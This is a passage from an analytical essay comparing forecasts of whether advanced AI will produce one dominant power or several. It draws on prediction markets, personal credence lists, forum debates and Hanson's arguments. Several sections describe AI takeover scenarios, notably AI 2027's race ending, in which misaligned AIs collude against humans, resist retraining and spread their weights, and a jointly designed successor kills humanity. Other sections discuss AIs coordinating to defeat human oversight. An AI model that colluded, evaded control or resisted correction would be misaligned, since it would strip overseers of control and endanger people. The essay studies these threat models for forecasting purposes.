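There is little evidence on whether people can make accurate forecasts this far ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce results, and that most arguments on either side rely on a few well-chosen anecdotes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report one of the few tests in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would get nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had not helped with the shorter forecasts.

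That result is mildly encouraging for long-range forecasting in general but less so for this question. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and whose past gives a rough idea of how often they change, whereas a singleton created by AI has no precedent, and the rule requires the economy to grow several times faster than it ever has. Tetlock and colleagues also had small samples and describe their study as a way to start a conversation.

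*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of its examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. It is hard to know which way to correct the singleton forecast for this underestimation. Faster progress could give the leading project a decisive advantage, but so far several companies have progressed quickly at once.

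In *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* (2024), Will Aldred, who worked at Metaculus when the AGI series began, advises basically deferring to the community prediction on short-term questions about subjects such as geopolitics, but examining the forecasters' reasoning on certain long-term questions before giving their numbers much weight. The singleton question has only three comments, so there is very little reasoning to examine.

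### How people have used the figure

People have cited the forecast anyway, usually as a sign that the matter is open. Pfau cited the 45% to support another writer's claim that current evidence doesn't justify ruling out a multipolar scenario. A forecast of 33% or 60% would have supported that claim just as well, since only near certainty of a singleton would count against it.

In an online debate about the welfare of AI systems, another commenter wrote that forecasters consider a multipolar scenario about 50% likely. The commenter feared that rival powers would race to send probes into space before anyone had thought carefully about what to do with the universe. This argument requires several powers that are actually competing, but the Metaculus question could also resolve No if the powers had made a treaty, if one AI held all the weapons but produced little, or if transformative AI had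 not arrived. The later fall to 33% raises the probability of a No, but not necessarily that of a race.

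## Three personal lists of credences: Anthis, Tomasik and Stafforini

Three writers put the chance of one dominant power at between 60% and 75%, well above the 33% on Metaculus. Their figures come from personal lists of credences, each covering dozens of claims about philosophy, physics, AI and other subjects. The lists contain almost no arguments, so the reasons for the figures have to come from notes on changes, comments and other essays.

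### Anthis's 75%

The highest figure comes from *My Answers to the Big Questions* (2021), by the researcher Jacy Anthis. As of the latest update, on 10 March 2026, Anthis gives a 75% chance that there will be "only one superintelligence rather than multiple" for long enough "that it will become more powerful than any single government". Anthis defines a superintelligence as an AI at least ten times smarter than the average human, but admits that "times" is vague.

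The claim doesn't require a loss of control, because the superintelligence could be obedient. Anthis also gives a 70% chance that AGI will not lead to the extinction of human society. So if 75 of 100 possible futures have a single superintelligence, AGI causes extinction in at most 30 of those 75, although humans might have lost control in some of the rest.

Anthis has raised the figure twice since January 2022, both times citing "generally shortening AI timelines", meaning that estimates of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier.

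| Update | Median year for AGI | Chance of a single superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 2062 to 2055 | 65%, no change |
| February 2023 | 2055 to 2048 | 65% to 70% |
| November 2024 | 2048 to 2036 | 70% to 75% |
| March 2026 | 2036 to 2032 | 75%, no change |

Anthis already put the chance at 65% when expecting AGI in 2062. Shorter timelines therefore explain only 10 of the 75 percentage points. Anthis chose not to argue for the beliefs on the list and gives no reason for the other 65.

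The list also contradicts itself about the time between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. In the main table, Anthis gives a 77% chance that the interval will be less than a year. In the log of changes, the claim is instead that it will be at least a year, and Anthis lowers the probability from 77% to 67% in March 2026, which implies a 33% chance of less than a year. Nothing else on the list settles which version is right. The difference matters because a shorter interval would mean a faster takeoff.

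### Do shorter timelines favour a single AI?

Anthis doesn't explain the connection. One possible reason is that governments and slower companies would have less time to prepare. Another is that few organisations could afford to run an early AGI. In March 2026 Anthis thought it more likely than before that people would build the first AGI with weaker algorithms and more computing power, so it might need over 1% of humanity's computing power to run at human speed. Fewer than a hundred such systems could then run at once. However, needing this much computing power would also make it hard for an AI to make many copies of itself, which would slow any attempt to pull ahead.

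The main objection is that a single winner depends on the leader's head start, and AGI can arrive early without anyone being far ahead. The AI researcher Beren (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that a self-improving AI can leave its rivals behind only if its capability doubles in much less time than they need to catch up. Suppose, for simplicity, that the leader and the runner-up improve at the same steady rate and the leader is three months ahead. If capability doubles every month, the leader is always eight times as capable as the runner-up. If it doubles every six months, the leader is only about 1.4 times as capable. Shorter timelines would therefore favour a single AI if they came with faster doubling, but would favour several if they came with a closer race.

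Anthis's reasons for expecting AGI sooner suggest a closer race. In February 2023, technical news had slightly lengthened Anthis's timelines, but growing investment of money and effort, including something like an arms race between Microsoft and Google, had shortened them overall. In March 2026, the reason was again the amount of money people were spending to race towards AGI. Money spread over several competitors brings AGI closer without necessarily putting any of them ahead.

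Beren also doubts that doubling will be very fast. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a leader in a fairly close race would finish only one or two rounds of improvement before others caught up. Building more chips and power plants takes months or years, however clever the AI is. The leader would have to turn its greater intelligence into power before its rivals finished improving their own AIs. Sabotaging their computers might be quick enough, but winning elections or cornering markets would probably take too long. Beren is only weakly confident in this, because an AI might learn new skills without retraining, as people do, or quickly improve the ordinary software around the model.

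Shorter timelines alone therefore seem to be weak evidence for a single AI, but reversing both increases would only lower the 75% to 65%.

### The play-money market on the same claim

The Manifold market that has stood at 64% covers Anthis's claim in nearly the same wording and has had only 18 traders. Its creator will judge the outcome and wants the rules to match what Anthis meant. The market's agreement with Anthis's list is weak support for the list, because the market links to it and traders could read Anthis's credence before betting.

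In the comments, Anthis said the market should resolve Yes if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before anyone creates a second. Anthis counts only general AIs as superintelligences, not those that excel in a single domain.

The claim is about a head start, which doesn't determine how many AIs eventually rule. Suppose the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any government in June, and a rival company completes another in August. The answer is Yes, but if both AIs then escape human control, have different goals and share power because neither can defeat the other, the result is a multipolar takeover. If the rival's AI arrives in May instead, the answer should be No, even if the first AI destroys it in July and rules alone, which would be a unified takeover.

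Overtaking any single government is also a weaker condition than becoming a singleton in Bostrom's sense, although the market's title uses the word "singleton". An AI stronger than the United States might still lose to an alliance of the United States, China and several companies with slightly weaker AIs.

### Tomasik's 72% and Stafforini's 70%, later 60%

Brian Tomasik, in *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, gives a 72% chance that "Earth will eventually be controlled by a singleton of some sort". Tomasik, who writes mainly about how to reduce suffering, warns that "most of my numbers are just quick intuitive guesses about somewhat vague propositions". A few of the others came from careful thought, but Tomasik doesn't mark which ones, so the difference between 72% and, say, 65% can't be treated as meaningful.

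In 2015 Tomasik's friend Pablo Stafforini answered the same questions in *My beliefs* and gave the singleton 70%, close to Tomasik's 72%. To avoid being influenced, Stafforini deleted Tomasik's answers from a copy of the table, sorted the questions alphabetically and looked at Tomasik's numbers only after recording every answer. Even so, friends who discuss these subjects can still share the same reasons and mistakes. Stafforini commented only on their largest disagreements, which did not include this question, and does not seem to have argued for the singleton figure elsewhere.

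By November 2020 the figure had fallen to 60%. *My beliefs, updated* rates the "resilience" of this credence, meaning how well it would probably survive further thought, as medium. Stafforini doesn't explain the fall. The same update raised the chance that humans will go extinct within millions of years for some reason other than AGI from 10% to 40%. One possible explanation for the whole fall is the higher chance of extinction before a singleton forms.

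### How much depends on a fast takeoff

All three writers think a slow or "soft" takeoff is more likely than a fast one. Anthis gives 70% to a takeoff slower than the midpoint of the 2021 debate. Tomasik gives 70% to a soft takeoff, and Stafforini gave it 55% in 2015 and 60% in 2020.

From these figures we can work out how likely each writer must think one dominant power is after a slow takeoff. Anthis gives a 30% chance to a fast takeoff and a 75% chance to a single superintelligence. Even if every fast takeoff produced a single superintelligence, the other 45 percentage points would have to come from the 70% chance of a slow takeoff. Anthis's figures therefore imply at least a 64% chance (45/70) that a slow takeoff would produce a single superintelligence.

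| List | One dominant power | Slow takeoff | Lowest consistent chance of one dominant power after a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis, 2026 | 75% | 70% | 64% |
| Tomasik | 72% | 70% | 60% |
| Stafforini, 2015 | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Stafforini, 2020 | 60% | 60% | 33% |

The calculation assumes that a takeoff happens in every future. Tomasik's and Stafforini's minimums would be lower if humans might form a world government without ever building AGI.

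Anthis's 64% is harder to defend than Tomasik's 60%, because Anthis's claim requires one AI to get ahead of every government before a second superintelligence exists. In a slow takeoff with several strong companies, the leader may have only a few months to do this. The time available depends on how slow the takeoff is, and defining "slow" by the midpoint of a debate doesn't give a definite speed. Tomasik's singleton can take centuries to form, so a slow takeoff is a much smaller obstacle to it.

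### Tomasik's argument for an eventual singleton

Tomasik argues that a singleton is likely in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay from May 2014. The Center on Long-Term Risk hosts a version last updated in January 2019. Tomasik predicts a soft takeoff, because AI has almost always advanced in small steps and any rich group close to the leader could use the same faster machines. He thought it extremely unlikely that one of the AI companies of the time would come to dominate the world on its own, and guessed that human-level AI was about 90 years away. This is further evidence that a high credence in a singleton doesn't require short timelines.

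Tomasik expects many AIs of similar ability to maintain a balance of power "at least for a while" after a slow takeoff, until one faction takes over or the competing factions reach a stable agreement. Unlike a human king, who can lose power to rebellious servants, a ruling AI could reprogram its servants to want to obey, so only outside enemies could threaten it. Like Hoffman, Tomasik concludes that competition can give way to a singleton but not the reverse.

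If this is right, even a small chance of a singleton each century adds up. At 1% per century, the total chance reaches 72% after about 12,700 years and keeps rising towards 100%. The remaining 28% must then come from doubts about the argument or from the possibility that civilisation ends first.

Tomasik has similar doubts, since a singleton that is only an agreement between factions with different aims could break down. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik adds that AGI may turn out to be a "society" of interacting parts with no overall goal, and that wars and revolutions might continue after AIs with alien values have taken over. Weaker powers may also unite against one that threatens to dominate them, though they may join it instead. A ruling AI that keeps improving itself may be unable to check that its more intelligent successors will share its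 goals. But constant surveillance and the ability to edit rebellious impulses out of software could make obedience far more durable than in past dictatorships.

Another of Tomasik's essays, *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), concludes that it "remains unclear" whether competition or a unified government will shape the future. It describes how single cells joined into organisms and people into nation states, and it cites Bostrom's view that a singleton is more likely than not. Tomasik's 72% is therefore not independent of Bostrom's credence. Tomasik also warns against relying too heavily on theoretical arguments for dramatic changes in how the world works, since one can often find convincing arguments for opposite conclusions. This warning applies to the argument for a singleton, which is theoretical and predicts such a change.

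### A multipolar takeover can still lead to a singleton

Tomasik and Stafforini ask about what will happen "eventually", so a high credence in a singleton is compatible with a high credence in a multipolar takeover. If rival AIs took power from humans in 2045 and merged two hundred years later, that future would count towards the 72%. The remaining 28% is therefore neither the probability of a multipolar takeover nor an upper limit on it.

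The words "of some sort" make the category broader still. Bostrom allows for a singleton that consists of a self-enforcing moral code, under which agents favour others who follow the code until joining is in everyone's interest. Several AIs with different goals could live under such a code without any of them being able to overrule the others. If they had taken power from humans, the world would be both a singleton and the result of a multipolar takeover. People also dispute where to draw the line between one agent and several, and Tomasik has debated the point elsewhere.

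A singleton can also form without an AI takeover. Tomasik gives a 25% chance of a full world government before human-level AGI, down from 35% in the 2015 version of the list, which asked about "a world government" without the word "full". The singleton figure was 72% both times. If every such government counted as a singleton, up to 25 of those 72 percentage points could come from humans uniting the world before AGI. In 2020, Stafforini gave only a 10% chance of a world government before AGI, so at least 50 of Stafforini's 60 points for a singleton must come from futures in which no world government precedes AGI. Neither writer estimates how many of the remaining singletons would be AIs outside human control.

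## When copies of one AI count as a single actor

A commenter on the EA Forum put the chance of a "unipolar takeoff" above 50% and below 90% if all copies of one model count as a single actor. The commenter also agreed that a multipolar takeoff is more likely than not if AIs with notably different values count as separate actors. Both comments are on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the record of a September 2021 chat with the AI researcher.

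### One AI far ahead, or several with similar values

The commenter who gave the figure (the forecaster) was arguing with a sceptic who doubted that any single AI would get far ahead of everyone else. The sceptic argued that Russia has thousands of geniuses and plenty of weapons but probably still couldn't take over the world. The sceptic also thought that other countries would intervene if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, and that developers could train several AIs with different values to watch one another, much as rulers protect themselves against military coups. The sceptic still expected humans to lose control eventually, but through the interactions of many AIs over time.

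The forecaster replied that the Spanish conquistadors fought one another during their conquests and still won, with about a hundred native allies for every Spaniard. American and Chinese AIs might likewise each persuade the local humans that the other side's AI is worse, and use those humans to fight until one AI or coalition wins. This story supports the idea that humans would fail to unite against AIs, but it is weaker support for a unipolar takeoff, because the humans lose control while the AIs are still at war.

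The forecaster then made two claims. The more confident one was that AIs will probably cooperate well enough to stop humans from keeping control by playing them off against each other. The range of 50% to 90% belongs to a stronger claim, which is true if either of these things happens:

- One AI, or one "copy-clan", gets far enough ahead of the others during the relevant period.
- The leading AIs have such similar values and worldviews that a serious failure to cooperate "isn't on the table".

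The forecaster didn't say how the probability is split between the two conditions. Neither requires a loss of human control, so the claim would also be true if one company's obedient AI got far ahead. The figure concerns only the takeoff, while Tomasik's 72% is for an eventual singleton.

The sceptic preferred to call a takeoff multipolar whenever it involves agents with "nontrivially different values". The forecaster wanted to ask whether conflict is a significant possibility, since conflict is the main reason to care about the distinction. But the forecaster accepted that, under the sceptic's definition, a multipolar takeoff is more likely than a unipolar one.

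The two answers are consistent because some futures count as unipolar under one definition and multipolar under the other. To use invented figures, if the forecaster gives 70% to a unipolar takeoff in their own sense and 60% to a multipolar one in the sceptic's sense, the total is 130%, so futures that are both must have a probability of at least 30%. In those futures, AIs with different values exist, but either one of them is far ahead or they have no serious conflict.

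If AIs took over in such a future, the takeover would usually be unified, because one AI could overrule the rest or all of them would act together. The forecaster's definition is therefore closer to the distinction between unified and multipolar takeovers, but it can still be hard to apply. The sceptic observed that people treat the United States as one actor although its 330 million people have different values, and that even a single person has conflicting emotions.

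### Whether copies share goals

The forecaster expected a unipolar takeoff because it would probably be fast and because the leading AIs would be similar to one another, which is called "homogeneity". In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues that they will be very similar. Training the first advanced AI will cost far more than running it, so its developer will be able to run many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license that AI than to train their own. A government that refuses to depend on a foreign AI will probably copy the method that has already worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. Later AIs will also resemble the first one, since developers will build on it or use it to help develop them. By the time smaller and more reckless groups can afford an equivalent system, the leading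 AIs will be far ahead of it.

Hubinger concludes that the AIs will probably be either all aligned or all misaligned, and that misaligned ones could easily coordinate. They could all behave well until a joint takeover was likely to succeed. But a homogeneous takeoff need not be unipolar. Hubinger thinks it quite plausible that many organisations will use AIs with basically the same structure and alignment.

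The prediction about licensing now looks doubtful. The AI Futures Project observed at the start of 2026 that a few companies seemed to be competing for the lead, and expected a wider variety of powerful models as a result. Models trained by similar methods can also have different values. AI companies commonly train a model to follow written principles, but each company writes its own. Kokotajlo and Lifland, both of the AI Futures Project, mention OpenAI's "Spec" and Anthropic's "Constitution" as examples.

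A commenter on Hubinger's post raised the related objection that AIs might share their algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning, the extra training that prepares a model for particular tasks. The commenter expected alignment to depend heavily on fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that once an AI is general enough to do every task, fine-tuning mostly specifies which task to do and doesn't change the AI's ultimate goals. They were writing at the time of GPT-3, when nobody could test either view on an AI with lasting goals of its own.

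The sceptic on the EA Forum thought that even tiny differences in training data, or in the random elements of training, could produce noticeably different values. Most humans share the same learning algorithm and have fairly similar experiences, yet their values differ a lot. This is a good argument about models that developers train separately, but it is weaker for copies of a single trained model, because they start with identical weights. But copies that keep learning from different experiences could still develop different values.

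Even perfect copies can be rivals, like Carlsmith's cloned egoists, if their preferences are "indexical", meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. Two identical AIs that both want the world to contain as many computer chips as possible have no reason to fight. If each instead wants to control as many chips as possible itself, they will compete. The commenter who raised this problem under Hubinger's post added that humans are structurally very similar and often fail to reach agreements.

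Hubinger accepted that AIs may have indexical preferences, at least when they serve human users who have them, but still expected AIs to be much more alike than humans are. Hubinger thought most of the danger in bargaining comes from humans and aligned AIs facing a misaligned AI, which would rarely happen in a homogeneous takeoff. This reply doesn't cover a takeover by misaligned AIs that each want power for themselves.

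Homogeneity could make takeovers unified more often than takeoffs in general, because AIs that coordinate well may be more likely to succeed in taking over. The sceptic's proposal supports the same conclusion, since AIs with different values might report one another's plots. The forecaster's range would then be too low as an estimate of how often a takeover would be unified. But it would be too high if competition between developers makes takeover much more likely, because many of the extra takeovers would involve rival AIs.

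### Cooperation between AIs with different goals

AIs with different goals could still act as one if they could rely on each other's promises. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), describes a factual disagreement with Yudkowsky over whether superintelligent AIs would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Yudkowsky thinks they would, and Hotz thinks they would not.

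In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, they might each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 point each, although both would prefer 3.

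Exact copies in the same situation might escape this trap. They would make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 point each, and both do better by cooperating. But if one copy worked for the American government and another for the Chinese government, they would have different information and might choose differently. Two unrelated AIs would need some other way to predict each other, such as inspecting each other's code. Hotz expects AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices" rather than formal systems, which would make inspection difficult.

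Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that superintelligences would form a natural coalition that excludes humans, because they could verify each other's intentions or jointly build systems that they all trust. This would create a balance of power among the AIs. A takeover by this coalition is hard to classify as unified or multipolar. The AIs would act as one against humans, but "balance of power" suggests that they would remain separate parties, none of which could overrule the rest.

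The sceptic asked what would happen if humans banned AIs from coordinating, since people who plan a coup often have to worry about informers. The sceptic did not expect such a ban to keep humans in charge for very long.

### Shorter timelines as a reason to expect a single leader

In 2022, a commenter argued to Paul Christiano that anyone who expects AI sooner should also expect a more unipolar takeoff. Christiano had listed where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky, and had put the chance of a "singularity", a period of extremely fast technological change, at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The commenter thought that most of the disagreements would remain if Christiano raised the 2030 figure to 50%, but that he should then also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, fewer useful warning signs and a higher chance of catastrophe.

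The commenter doesn't say how much more unipolar an earlier singularity would be. The reasoning is that it would leave less time to prepare. In Christiano's typical future, as the commenter imagined it, humans are still in control in 2035, policymakers understand the risks, and alignment research has had 13 more years to develop.

Less preparation makes a takeover more likely, but a single winner still depends on the leader's head start, as with Anthis's 75%. If AI reaches this level by 2030, it may have been easier to build than Christiano thought, which would also make it easier for rivals to build. Christiano does not seem to have answered the point about unipolarity. When another reader found 40% by 2040 surprisingly low, Christiano explained that "years rather than decades" referred to the time between AI's first large economic effects and a complete transformation.

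The more important disagreement seems to be about what happens to a small lead. According to *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a personal wiki, Kokotajlo and Christiano both expect AI to change the world significantly before it reaches a critical level, both expect an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI), and neither expects one project to jump suddenly ahead of everyone else combined. The table lists only one difference between them. Kokotajlo thinks a single project can still get massively ahead, by investing much more or by turning a small lead into a large one, and Christiano doesn't. The table also notes that Kokotajlo has several scenarios in mind.

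### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Scott Alexander and others, includes copies of one AI, rival AIs and a bargain between AIs. In the "race" ending, one of two, the leading American company, OpenBrain, runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI with goals of its own. The individual copies are indifferent to being shut down, but the group as a whole aims to survive and expand. Medium-sized groups within it also have this aim and could in principle come into conflict, though the story doesn't explore this.

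AI 2027 describes a scenario in which an AI called Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Soon 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a memory and work almost as one mind. In this scenario, humans probably have their last plausible chance to stay in control at the end of 2027.

Agent-5 has one serious rival, the Chinese AI DeepCent-2, which is also misaligned but has somewhat different goals. In 2028 the two agree to support each other's interests against humans, while each encourages its own country to build more weapons. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Governments believe it will serve America, China and everyone else, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals. In mid-2030 it wipes out humanity with biological weapons and drones.

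The gradual replacement is meant to make the deal safe for both AIs. Suppose Consensus-1 runs on 30% of each side's computers when one side breaks the agreement. That side would have to fight all of its opponent's computers and the 30% of its own that enforce the treaty. Cheating becomes more dangerous as the replacement continues, so the AIs don't need to trust each other much.

| Period | What happens | One AI or several? |
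|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Humans lose their last plausible chance of control | Several: Agent-5 leads, but DeepCent has its own AI about three months behind |
| 2028 | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 agree to work together against humans | Multipolar if neither can overrule the other |
| 2029 | Consensus-1 replaces both AIs | Changes from multipolar to unified |
| 2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost all humans | Unified |

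Whether the takeover counts as the work of one AI or several depends on the date used, as it does whenever AIs are replaced by a common successor. In the chapter titled "Takeover", two AIs with different goals exist when humans lose the ability to prevent the takeover, but only one is left by 2030.

The 2028 entry in the table also depends on how strong DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, is. If Agent-5 could defeat it, the takeover would already be unified and Agent-5 would have little reason to compromise. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, gives a 69.9% chance that DeepCent-2 would have enough leverage to make Agent-5 prefer a deal to competition, assuming that negotiating itself has no downside. A weaker AI might have leverage if, for example, it could get China to bomb American data centres. Gatlen describes these numbers as intuition, so 69.9% is only a rough estimate.

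Gatlen is more doubtful about the common successor, because the weaker AI could hardly check whether the stronger one was cheating in the design. An AI's values are also spread throughout its network, and Gatlen gives a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its values and transfer them accurately. Gatlen even doubts the step from Agent-4 to Agent-5, giving only a 7.4% chance that Agent-4 could align a successor well enough within a month. If Agent-4 failed, it and Agent-5 might also have different goals, in which case they would count as two actors.

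As an alternative to a merger, Gatlen suggests a lottery. Suppose a fight would have a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of Agent-5 winning, and a 10% chance of DeepCent's AI winning. Each AI could double its chance of ending up in control by agreeing to delete one of them at random, with Agent-5 surviving 80% of the time and DeepCent's AI 20%. They would still need a way to ensure the loser was deleted, and no stronger third party exists to enforce the result.

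These objections make Consensus-1 less plausible, but they don't make a lasting multipolar world much more likely. The lottery and the fight each leave one AI, unless the fight destroys both. A multipolar world would last only if the two AIs remained in a stalemate, a possibility Gatlen's example doesn't include.

### What the scenario's writers have said since

*AI 2027* gives no probability for its "race" ending or for a common successor. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the scenario shows roughly the most likely timing of events, and that their median date for AGI was somewhat later. The team wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. A story written this way can contain the most likely event at every step and still be very unlikely as a whole. If ten steps each had an 80% chance, all ten would happen only about 11% of the time.

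Alexander defended the choice of a single leading American company, OpenBrain, by arguing that an intelligence explosion would turn even a small head start into a large gap in ability. As Gatlen points out, this makes it odd that a Chinese company, DeepCent, stays close enough to bargain when the other American companies do not. DeepCent's theft of an earlier OpenBrain model partly explains how it keeps up. But if other American companies also stay close, the takeover could begin with more than two AIs.

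In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, roughly ten minds will decide almost everything. Kokotajlo thus counts a million copies as one mind, much as the EA Forum commenter counted a copy-clan as one actor. The figures allow for anywhere from one to fifteen such minds. At the time of the interview, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2029, and Kokotajlo still expected an AI takeover unless humanity changed course.

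In January 2026 the project published Steven Veld's scenario about Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3, in which three American companies are within a month of one another in AI development. It takes the idea of copies as one actor further than *AI 2027* does. Agent-4 spreads its weights across the internet, and more than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. The copies still count as one party in the final bargain and receive a single share of space. They can be treated as one party only because the scenario assumes that Agent-4 can stop its users from changing its goals through further training.

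Veld tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it enforced a treaty for many nations, but both ran into problems. Veld wasn't sure whether returning to a common enforcer reflected something real or a lack of imagination. The deal could also collapse, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would try to take over, and Veld found it hard to predict which outcome was more likely. The 10% chance of takeover mentioned in the story is the AIs' own estimate at one point in the plot, not a forecast by the project.

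AI Futures Project also expects events to depend more on the speed of takeoff than on the date, and thinks many of the same dynamics would appear in 2030 or 2035. If so, the move to a later median gives little reason to expect more rival AIs. A better reason is that several companies are near the lead. The project has since updated its timelines, including in August 2026, but doesn't seem to have published a probability that a takeover would be unified.

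## Estimates that a single dominant AI is unlikely

Some writers think it very unlikely that one AI will dominate. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson gave one version of this outcome "much less than one percent probability overall". A commenter on the forum LessWrong gave a 90% probability that there will be no lasting singleton AI. They and several others argue by comparing AI with groups such as insect colonies, armies, companies and empires. These comparisons are useful only if software that can copy itself behaves in similar ways.

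### The 90% against a lasting singleton

The LessWrong comment was an entry in a game in which people posted beliefs they expected other readers to reject. It makes three claims, each with a credence:

- A singleton AI "is not a stable equilibrium" and is therefore "highly unlikely" to dominate our future light cone (90%).
- Being far more intelligent than any person would not make an AI unbeatable by humanity as a whole (75%).
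- Beings with values very different from ours will be much more likely to trade and compromise with humans than to attack them (60%).

Our future light cone is the part of the universe that a signal sent from Earth today could ever reach, so the first claim is about the very long run. It could still be true if one AI ruled the Earth for ten thousand years and then broke up. The wording is also ambiguous, because the 90% could be the chance that no singleton dominates or the commenter's confidence that a singleton is "highly unlikely".

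The argument is that signals can't travel faster than light, so an AI spread over a large region has to act through local agents that can't wait for instructions. If it controls them tightly, they will do their jobs less well, but if it gives them freedom, they may pursue aims of their own. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Armies face it too, since units that can make their own decisions usually fight better than units that wait for orders.

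Another participant objected that ant colonies mostly avoid the problem, and blamed human selfishness on evolution. The commenter replied that worker bees favour their closest relatives when choosing which larvae to raise as queens, that ants from different colonies often fight, and that large human organisations have much more internal conflict than insect colonies.

The bees are a poor comparison for copied software because workers can favour relatives only if the bees in a hive differ genetically, and copies of a program can be identical. Cancer, which a third participant mentioned, is a better comparison because cells with almost the same genes turn against the body, though it involves copying errors and software can copy itself with almost none. Even accurately copied local agents must learn, however, and learning can change them. One participant thought that a singleton could prevent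 this only by giving up all adaptability, for instance by storing its agents' instructions in memory that can't change and regularly wiping everything else.

A singleton might accept that inefficiency if losing control would be worse, and the inefficiency would matter less once it had no rivals to exploit it. The principal-agent problem therefore seems a bigger obstacle to becoming a singleton than to remaining one, although the commenter's claim is about remaining one. The commenter also admitted that they regard a singleton as a dystopia and may underestimate its probability for that reason.

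An essay in the magazine Palladium takes a similar position but gives no probability. Its author thinks that minds and states stay united only while they face outside resistance, and that a power with no enemies left would split into factions, much as military branches, intelligence agencies and cities compete even when they share ultimate values. The author adds that researchers have failed to design an AI that could provably trust its own copies, and suspects the reasons are mathematical, because results such as Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself. But people cooperate without proofs, and copies of an AI might too. The split the author predicts would also come only after one AI had won, so a unified takeover could still happen first.

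### What Hanson's figure covers

Hanson's figure comes from a long dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky about "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's definition, a local jump in capability over weeks or hours that leaves one AI far smarter than anything else. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Hanson describes a scenario in which a small team makes a big improvement to its AI, which then helps to find more. Within hours to months, the AI is more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including all other AIs.

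In 2023, Hanson gave a probability of much less than 1% to a scenario that requires six conditions. A technical advance must be unusually large, improve the AI's abilities broadly, and stay secret within one project for a long time. The AI must also become an agent, its values must change radically as it grows, and its owners must fail to notice despite testing and monitoring it heavily. If each condition had a 40% chance given the ones before it, all six would hold only 0.4% of the time, so the overall probability can be below 1% even if no single condition is very unlikely.

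The chance of one dominant AI must therefore be at least as high as Hanson's figure, and could be much higher, because an AI could dominate without secrecy or without its values changing. An obedient AI could also make its owner dominant.

Commenters have attributed other figures to Hanson. One reported that he gave about 1% to an AI built by a very small group taking over the world, and a range of 1% to 50% to existential risk from AI of every kind, including arms races and evolution among AIs. Another guessed that he would give perhaps 5% to a foom that destroys all value and 10% or 20% to a fast takeoff in general. These second-hand reports and guesses deserve less weight than the published wording.

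### Why Hanson expects no single winner

Hanson argues that innovation mostly consists of many small steps in many places. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he cites citation counts for research papers as evidence. In every field, most papers get few citations, and the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. He also points to the best locomotives since about 1800. Their speed and efficiency rose fairly smoothly, and the largest jumps made up only a small part of the overall improvement.

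In Hanania's interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson says that the biggest changes in history (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) each sped up the growth of the whole world economy. Foom would require a change at least as large, but concentrated in one tiny part of the world. Firms and cities can improve themselves too, and none has taken over the world. In *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) recalls that Marx and Engels expected monopolists to merge until a few big firms ran everything, and compares this to the common expectation that wars will end with one empire ruling the world.

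Hanson still forecasts fast change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his prediction that, if past trends continue, the world economy will enter a transition of about a decade within the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others.

Whether a single AI could dominate depends partly on how many big discoveries remain. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), Hanson asked how often powerful insights occur and how many AI would need. Twenty insights that each double an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. Hanson thought this was nowhere near enough, because an AI able to take over the world would have to be roughly as capable as all of humanity. That is about ten billion times the ability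 of one person, or about 33 doublings. If AI improves mainly by accumulating many small pieces of knowledge that developers share, the whole industry could grow very fast without anyone getting far ahead.

### Are AIs like firms?

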